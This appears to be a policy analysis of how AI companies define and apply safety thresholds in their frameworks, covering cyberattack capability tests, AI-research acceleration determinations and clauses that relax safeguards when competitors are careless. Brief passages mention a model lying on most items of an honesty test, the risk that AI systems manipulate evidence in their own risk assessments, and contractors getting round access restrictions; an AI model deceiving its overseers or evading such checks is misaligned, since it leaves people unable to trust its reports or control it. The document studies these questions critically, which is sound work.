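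Anthropic argues that the old wording covered models it had never meant to cover. This is plausible because a model that summarises research papers well gives real help to a weapons team, but also to every other laboratory. The company also disclosed that its models might meet the old standard, so outsiders can compare the conclusions under both wordings. However, Anthropic had already set aside the literal reading in April, before it changed the text, so the policy limited that decision only as much as Anthropic's own view of the policy's purpose required.

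Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a leading company to move a threshold or find a way to ignore it if its model crosses it harmlessly, and he expects a company to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it falls just below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions in this way. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a case should not count, because people hurrying to release a model are good at finding reasons why it shouldn't. The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, although the company had signalled the revision the month before.

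The lower threshold still contains the words "significantly help", but this matters less in practice because Anthropic already applies the corresponding protections. The way Anthropic applies the higher threshold may also retain some of the old vagueness. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, says the company asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. Acceleration is a matter of degree, so a company that counted it would again need to decide how much acceleration is enough.

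### Cyberattacks in April 2026

Even a vague threshold requires a company to say whether a model has reached it. In April 2026, OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks but Anthropic did not, and within about two weeks each company introduced a model with strong hacking abilities.

OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High on 23 April. In response it added safeguards and started a Trusted Access programme, and it reported its results in a system card. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten runs.

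Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on the same simulated network. Anterola and colleagues report that it completed the attack in six of ten runs, compared with none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Those results may come from a later version than the one available in early April, but even one complete run would have shown that the model could carry out the full attack. Anthropic's policy did not require a response to this result.

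Anthropic still restrained the model. It delayed Mythos, somewhat to its own disadvantage, as its chief executive later pointed out. Mythos Preview also had ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic treated it as having crossed the lower biological threshold. Those protections include security that makes the model's weights harder to steal, whatever the thief wants to use them for. But Anthropic describes the ASL-3 limits on users as "narrowly focused" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not necessarily stop someone who asked for help with a cyberattack.

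The Next Web reports that a few contractors got around the access restrictions by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they used for work outside their assignments. Mythos Preview was exposed this way for about two weeks. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. It found no theft of model weights or customer data.

Anthropic may well have been the more cautious of the two companies that month, since it delayed its model while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Outsiders could ask whether those safeguards matched OpenAI's published requirements for High, but Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks set no threshold, so they had no equivalent text for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking that policy. OpenAI's framework also set a second threshold, Critical, and in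 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's response a functioning commitment. They also call the result for GPT-5.5 a "clear" crossing, which is too strong because the threshold does not mention the simulated network or the number of attacks a model must complete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the word "automating" may put the threshold in the wrong place, since a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it replaced them.

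Anthropic also did not list cyberattacks among the main threats in its August Risk Report. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to count as a main threat, but thinks the company needs to address them in practice. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, still has no cyber threshold.

### The case for leaving numbers out

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its framework that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024, it explained that a fixed test may miss a new danger or signal danger well before it is real.

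The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this position. Language models outperformed experts on several written biology tests, yet they did not clearly help novices complete the trial's tasks. A company that had promised in 2023 to treat a certain test score as proof of danger might have been badly wrong. The researchers also note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice, so any number a company chose would be partly arbitrary. Anthropic included numbers in its threshold for AI research and has since revised that threshold twice.

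*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a different reason to worry less about exact thresholds, at least for models that customers can use only through a company's own servers. The reviewer expects small-scale misuse to come to light first, so the company can withdraw the model before large-scale misuse occurs. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which criminals attempt constantly. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be large-scale, and it does not apply to a stolen model.

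These arguments are better reasons for leaving out a number than for leaving out other details. OpenAI could name a baseline without any new science, and Anthropic added one when it reworded its novel-weapons threshold. A company could also name the kind of trial it will rely on and commit to a rule for ambiguous results, such as treating the threshold as crossed unless the trial rules out a doubling of success. The choice of a doubling would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would make it before seeing its own model's results.

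Narrower scenarios also make thresholds more precise. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make such attacks very unlikely, and proposes concrete capability thresholds that would indicate when AI was eroding them. But GovAI notes that other biological threats, including those from states, need separate analysis. A company would therefore need several such thresholds to replace a single broad one.

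### Common numerical floors

Anterola and colleagues would go further and give all companies the same minimum thresholds, measured in the same way, though each company could set stricter ones.

For cyberattacks, they propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step attack at least once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this condition. An auditor could repeat the test, and the companies would no longer disagree about what "reasonably hardened" means. The leading models would soon all meet this minimum threshold, so it would no longer distinguish between them, but it would still show that they all need the safeguards.

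It is harder to decide how strong those safeguards should be. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With their illustrative figures, the most advanced models would add $67.9 billion a year if any customer could use them. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. They conclude that public access exceeds the acceptable level and that only internal use is clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits showed that the controls worked.

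This conclusion depends heavily on the reference level. One billion dollars is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so a model that made criminals even slightly more productive would exceed it. Safeguards would have to prevent more than 98% of the $67.9 billion in additional harm to bring it below that level. The comparison is also inexact, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because the legal figure refers to a single incident, while most of their total comes from a year of smaller crimes such as phishing.

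The estimate is also weak because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, calculated single values that don't reflect the uncertainty in those inputs, and assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. They tested the last assumption and found that $18.25 billion would remain even if better defences cancelled all the additional harm from common crimes. The result for public access therefore holds under a large change in that assumption, but it might not if the reference level were higher.

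A company also cannot assume that its safeguards work as described. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Anthropic later searched those conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. A formula that gave the company full credit for its classifiers would still have underestimated the contractors' access, which is why Anterola and colleagues want audited measurements to replace their own guesses.

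They propose no number for biological weapons because they find the evidence too limited. They treat an attack as a series of stages and multiply the probabilities of success at each one. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the obstacle is information, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how AI affects several of the later, more practical stages.

This gap matters because a company that tests only one stage of an attack could miss most of a model's effect. Suppose an attack has four stages with success probabilities of 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, so the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A model that raised the first probability to 100% would double the overall rate to two in 1,000. If it also raised one of the 10% stages to 40%, the rate would reach eight in 1,000, but a company that tested only the first stage would detect only the doubling.

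Direct trials of the whole process would avoid this problem but would need to be very large. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, given the success rates they observed. A standard calculation suggests that raising that chance to 80% would require more than 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had. Companies release new models every few months, so the sponsor of such a trial would probably have replaced the tested models by the time the results came out.

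## How companies judge whether a threshold has been crossed

Companies seldom have time for large trials, so they usually decide on incomplete evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also have a stake in the answer, because they may have to build new safeguards, delay a release or stop training if they decide that it has.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that before version 3.0 the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

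Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic had replaced the old policy, so he had a reason to dwell on its faults. But people rarely volunteer that their own company was under pressure to reach convenient conclusions, so his account is good evidence that the pressure was real. It is weaker evidence that nobody gave in, because people who make slightly biased judgements usually believe them.

### From test results to a determination

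Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company first decided whether a model needed full testing. A model needed it if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, which meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full tests at any time.

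Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if users later improved it in foreseeable ways. If they could not show this, for example because the results were ambiguous, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic also decided how much evidence staff needed.

Even when its staff are honest about the evidence, a company can want a different answer than the public does about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating a model as dangerous would cost its developer $500 million in delays and extra safeguards. Wrongly deciding that the model is below the threshold would, on average, cost the developer $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people $18 billion.

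If the developer counts only its own losses, it should say yes when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 25% ($500 million ÷ $2 billion). If it counts everyone's losses, it should say yes above 2.5% ($500 million ÷ $20 billion). At a probability of 10%, the developer and the public could agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do. A strict precautionary rule helps because it requires the company to act at a lower probability than its own interests would suggest.

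### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. Anthropic has had a threshold for this since before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but has changed both the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it.

| Version | What counts as crossing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of misaligned models |
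| 2.2, higher threshold | A model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments, internal red-teaming and Risk Reports |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Much the same plans as in version 3.0 |

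Version 3.0 dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher. It kept the idea of a written case about misaligned models in a separate threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", under which Anthropic describes its models' behaviour and its monitoring in the Risk Reports.

#### Tests and staff surveys

Testing directly whether a model could replace a researcher is difficult, so Anthropic used an easier checkpoint in version 2.2. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude that the model had crossed neither AI research threshold. A model that passes may still be unable to do a researcher's job, so the company then needs other evidence.

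In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, whom it surveyed about their use of its models and later asked further questions. Anthropic did not publish the survey questions or details of the follow-up, but METR saw them when it reviewed the February Risk Report.

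Staff who use a model every day may have a better sense of its limits than any test can give, but they also work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and many own part of it. The follow-up is useful if it clears up misunderstandings, but it could bias the result if the company contacts only those who gave an inconvenient answer. To judge the survey, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, whom Anthropic contacted again and how many changed their answers.

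METR wrote two reviews of that report's section on AI research, one of the text it had received and one of a version with changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had let METR examine its reasoning but did not need METR's agreement.

By August the tests were even less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an independent blogger at ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and that its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

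#### How fast is twice as fast?

Version 3.4 relies more on the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says it defines a doubling of that pace as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers may write code much faster but still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as during the best extended period it has observed without such help. It must be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

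These conditions stop a hiring spree or a purchase of chips from triggering the threshold, but they also make the threshold harder to apply. Suppose an index of model ability normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 14 one year and 24 the next. If AI caused the increase to 14, the baseline stays at 10, and 24 is more than double that. If better data caused it, the baseline becomes 14, and progress would have to reach 28. The determination can therefore depend on why progress sped up earlier, which is harder to establish than whether it did.

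In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it. It put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products.

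METR checked this conclusion with access to the unredacted report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Zinner reports that METR also thought the public text understated the acceleration, because the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

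Over 11 weeks from mid-August, METR also conducted a wider study, published as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's benchmark scores, including those of three unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the result with estimates from Anthropic's earlier system cards. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

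| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall best guess for October 2026 | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |

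These figures are fairly consistent, but they are so close to 2 that whether they show a doubling depends on how the company treats uncertainty. Anthropic's best estimate from the benchmark scores was just short of a doubling, but the interval extends to 2.8, so a company that had to rule out a doubling could not have done so. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model had not crossed the threshold. The version 3.0 threshold instead applies once the company can "determine" that a model is capable of the required acceleration.

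Anthropic described a result of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2", which would also describe a result of 1.1. It could have published the number, or at least a range, so that readers knew how close the result was to 2.

METR's findings on the cause were less favourable to a "no". It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

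The same study shows why staff estimates cannot replace measurements of progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may have overestimated the gain, and even if they were roughly right, most of it did not lead to faster progress.

Specialists with good access still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but based her view on reading its report and Anthropic's policy, thought in November that the company seemed to have crossed it. This disagreement supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic's calls were not unreasonable, but it also shows that a company could have reached the opposite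 answer in good faith.

#### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic changed its answer on whether it had met the threshold in the documents for its share listing. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

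Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

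Anthropic's policy sensibly allows it to act on expectations. Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'* reports that the company told investors much of its evidence about acceleration came from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. A company that waited for proof might apply its safeguards a generation of models too late.

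But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster.

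That is a plausible reason to withhold the methods behind the speed-up. It is a weaker reason to withhold an overall forecast, since a competitor would learn little from an estimate that progress will be, say, 2.5 times as fast next year.

McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he has a say in these decisions (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). After the listing, each of the seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). He therefore has more at stake in the decisions than an independent risk officer would, though this does not show that money affected his judgement.

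Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Its policy already lists the steps it plans to take at this point, but some were not ready. For example, the project to record and monitor all critical AI development was not due until January 2027.

It is also unclear how the determination affects Anthropic's remaining promises to delay "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines by this threshold. Anthropic based the determination on an expectation and did not name a model that meets the threshold, so it could argue that no existing model is covered.

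Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news reached a wider audience on the eve of the listing, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article. The report apparently referred to the same determination. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company raised $81.3 billion.

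It may have been easier to answer "yes" in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose it. Faster research also appeals to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. Max Tegmark, who chairs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, made the point more harshly on 18 November, accusing Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage.

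Karnofsky's account of the pressure on determinations therefore needs qualifying. A company can have reason to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed, because of the safeguards this triggers, but it may also want to advertise the ability itself. If the threshold triggers few firm duties, commercial pressure could even favour finding that it has been crossed.

#### AI systems as a source of evidence

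The judgement could become harder as models take over more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures of AI development: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

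In version 3.0, the company had warned that AI systems at this threshold might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate evidence. It recommended that developers then meet very high standards of proof. If a company uses AI to rate how much work AI does, it may come to depend on a model for part of the evidence about whether that model is dangerous. Such ratings are not necessarily wrong, and people could check a sample by hand.

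### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also accept that a model has crossed a threshold but dispute what it must do in response. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' AI safety policies, alleges that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level.

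The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model that is good at hacking could cause damage without a malicious user. Gallagher, who presents the watchdog's case, writes that the High classification should have triggered these safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

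In Gallagher's paraphrase, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only if a model was High for cybersecurity and also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

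OpenAI's reading is sensible in that a model that needs constant supervision has fewer opportunities to do harm unnoticed. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so under its reading the safeguards also depended on a judgment it could not reliably make.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way, it would have needed the safeguards under either interpretation. OpenAI could reply that a rough judgement is good enough when a model is clearly far from autonomous, but it would then need to explain how it knows that this model is.

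The allegation comes from an advocacy group, and OpenAI disclosed the discrepancy itself. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, decided what it meant and benefited from the less demanding reading. No independent body could decide which reading was correct before the release, and Gallagher reports no ruling afterwards. OpenAI could clarify the wording for future models in its planned rewrite of the framework.

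Gallagher describes a dispute over whether a rule applied at all. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in models that carry out tasks by themselves.

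xAI's case shows that numbers alone would not solve the problem. The company had a numerical limit on a named test, and its model was well over that limit, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered.

Google's case concerns whether a product was a new model. Its framework requires new tests after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

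When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. Google later said that it had also run further evaluations and that they confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. The inference is reasonable but unproven. Even if Google's account is right, a rise of more than 50 points looks like a material increase, and Google could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing those evaluations with the update.

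### Precautionary designations in practice

Companies have also accepted the burden of extra safeguards before they had proof of danger. For example, Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 let the company protect the model without waiting for an experiment that might never produce a clear result.

Such designations also have drawbacks. Stronger filters can block legitimate researchers, and the company may have less reason to find out what its model can do once the protections are in place. Adding protections for one threshold does not show whether the model has crossed the next.

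OpenAI classified Astra more quickly. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and less than four weeks later it determined in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI decided against its own interests when it could have defended a less expensive answer for longer. Its Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without specifying how many, and OpenAI could have asked for more tests before it dropped the words "cannot rule out".

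OpenAI had less discretion than the wording suggests, however. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so a claim that the newest one posed little danger would have been hard to believe. Cyberattacks also leave evidence that other people can check. When OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical on 5 November, it reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. CNA reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began to release fixes.

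The researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. No biological test provides comparable proof, so a company can more easily maintain that its model has not crossed the threshold for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber despite its Critical rating, first to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work, with plans to include all approved customers of that programme within weeks. Restricting access is a real safeguard and loses OpenAI some sales. But the ability to find flaws, which earned the model its Critical rating, is also why security firms would buy it.

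### Do companies avoid costly answers?

The Astra determination is the best evidence that a company will sometimes give an answer that loses it time and money. It shows that companies don't always deny dangerous abilities. It is weaker evidence of how often they deny them, because a company announces a "yes" but may give little detail about a doubtful "no". In METR's review, unusually, outsiders saw the private evidence behind a "no". They found that the answer was defensible but close, and that the public report made it look less close than it was.

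Anthropic answered "yes" on AI research about nine months after it had removed most of the firm requirements attached to that answer. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky could see this as a success, since staff can be more candid about a model when candour will not force the company to stop. Critics could reply that Anthropic said "yes" only once doing so no longer required much of it. Both could be right, and the evidence cannot show how much removing the requirements affected the answer, because Anthropic's models also improved a great deal in those nine months.

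The cases suggest looking for evasion in the safeguards that follow a determination. OpenAI accepted the High label for GPT-5.3-Codex but disputed one set of safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 eight days after narrowing the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. A company under pressure can announce that a model has crossed a threshold, receive credit for caution and save money on the safeguards. Critics who want to know whether a determination was costly should therefore compare the safeguards the company required when it wrote the threshold with those it had in place when it released the model.

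## Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

A company can agree that its model has crossed a threshold and still apply weaker safeguards than it planned because a competitor has released an equally dangerous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed at the time took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

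These provisions rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The baseline could be what people can do without AI, the tools available in a past year, the company's previous model or a competitor's current model.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. But they object to using competitors' models as the baseline, which is rare in other fields. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biosecurity offers a partial precedent, since one more laboratory adds little risk if others already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

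### What the clauses allow

| Company and date of wording | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic's restrictions on its own models, in an "extreme emergency" | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI; press the US government to act |
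| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The case for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Explain the comparison in a Risk Report; get extra approval if it plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | Confirm the facts; avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk; give public notice; stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended security levels | None on public notice |
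| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | None on public notice |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 beta had no such clause. The company added one in version 2 and drew criticism for a sentence, quoted in Fortune (2025), that said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework is more restrictive than that sentence suggests, because OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, and must then meet the other conditions in the table.

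The most useful of these conditions is the duty to stay more protective than the competitor. If a rival's safeguards block 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's have to block more, and OpenAI has to stay ahead if the rival improves. Two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the less protective one would have no grounds for weakening its own further. But the least careful competitor still sets the minimum. A company that blocks 99% of dangerous requests could drop to 61% if it also judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

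OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. That passage does not require OpenAI to disclose how this affected its decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than competitors'. OpenAI may intend the stricter conditions to cover these decisions too, but the text does not connect the two.

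#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first exception was very narrow. It applied if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

The footnote that replaced it in October 2024 applied in many more situations. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was merely "on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first, and it did not have to remain safer than the competitor.

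GovAI concludes that this footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, including the commitment to pause. Many readers thought the pause commitment was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them. The promise Anthropic dropped in 2026 was therefore weaker than its prominent wording implied.

Under the earlier footnote, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under Version 3.0, it begins with less demanding safeguards and promises stricter ones only in certain competitive situations.

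Anthropic now addresses marginal risk in its Risk Reports. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe any benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. This gives outsiders more to examine than a notice alone would. However, apart from the ASL-3 protections Anthropic has promised to maintain, the policy sets no minimum safeguards that must stay in place whatever the comparison shows.

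#### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 in version 3.0 of its framework, which instead allowed the company to adjust its security levels if, for example, a model's abilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Version 3.1 has since replaced version 3.0.

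The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing what is already available. That is persuasive if the other model's weights are free to download. But "publicly available" could also describe a model that customers can use only through its developer's servers. The reasoning is much less persuasive in that case, because customers cannot train away the model's refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights.

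Meta's February 2025 framework makes the threshold itself depend on competitors' models. The test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have models that could each enable the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it. In that case, Meta's model would never trigger the safeguards, so Meta would not have to lower them.

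The test's result could also change after release. If the other company withdrew its model, Meta's would become the only one that enabled the attack, and it might then be too late to add safeguards. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

They use an asbestos example to show what is wrong with this kind of reasoning. Suppose someone works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

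Microsoft and Amazon have looser provisions. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available" tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with "existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other companies' models. In both cases, the baseline changes as new tools appear.

### What a company would need to know about its rival

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk.

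Companies struggle to answer the first question even about their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They know less about a competitor's models, and the competitor's published results may come from different tests or overstate what the models can do. Companies have occasionally tested one another's models, which helps. Safeguards are harder to compare than capabilities, because developers keep some of them secret and others can't be detected from the model's answers.

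Misjudging a competitor can lower safety in a way that misjudging a company's own model usually does not. If Heron's developer overestimates Heron, it adds safeguards that Heron does not need, but if it overestimates a rival's model, it may remove safeguards that Heron does need. A company under pressure to release also has a reason to believe that its rival is careless. GovAI makes a similar point about Anthropic's old footnote, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

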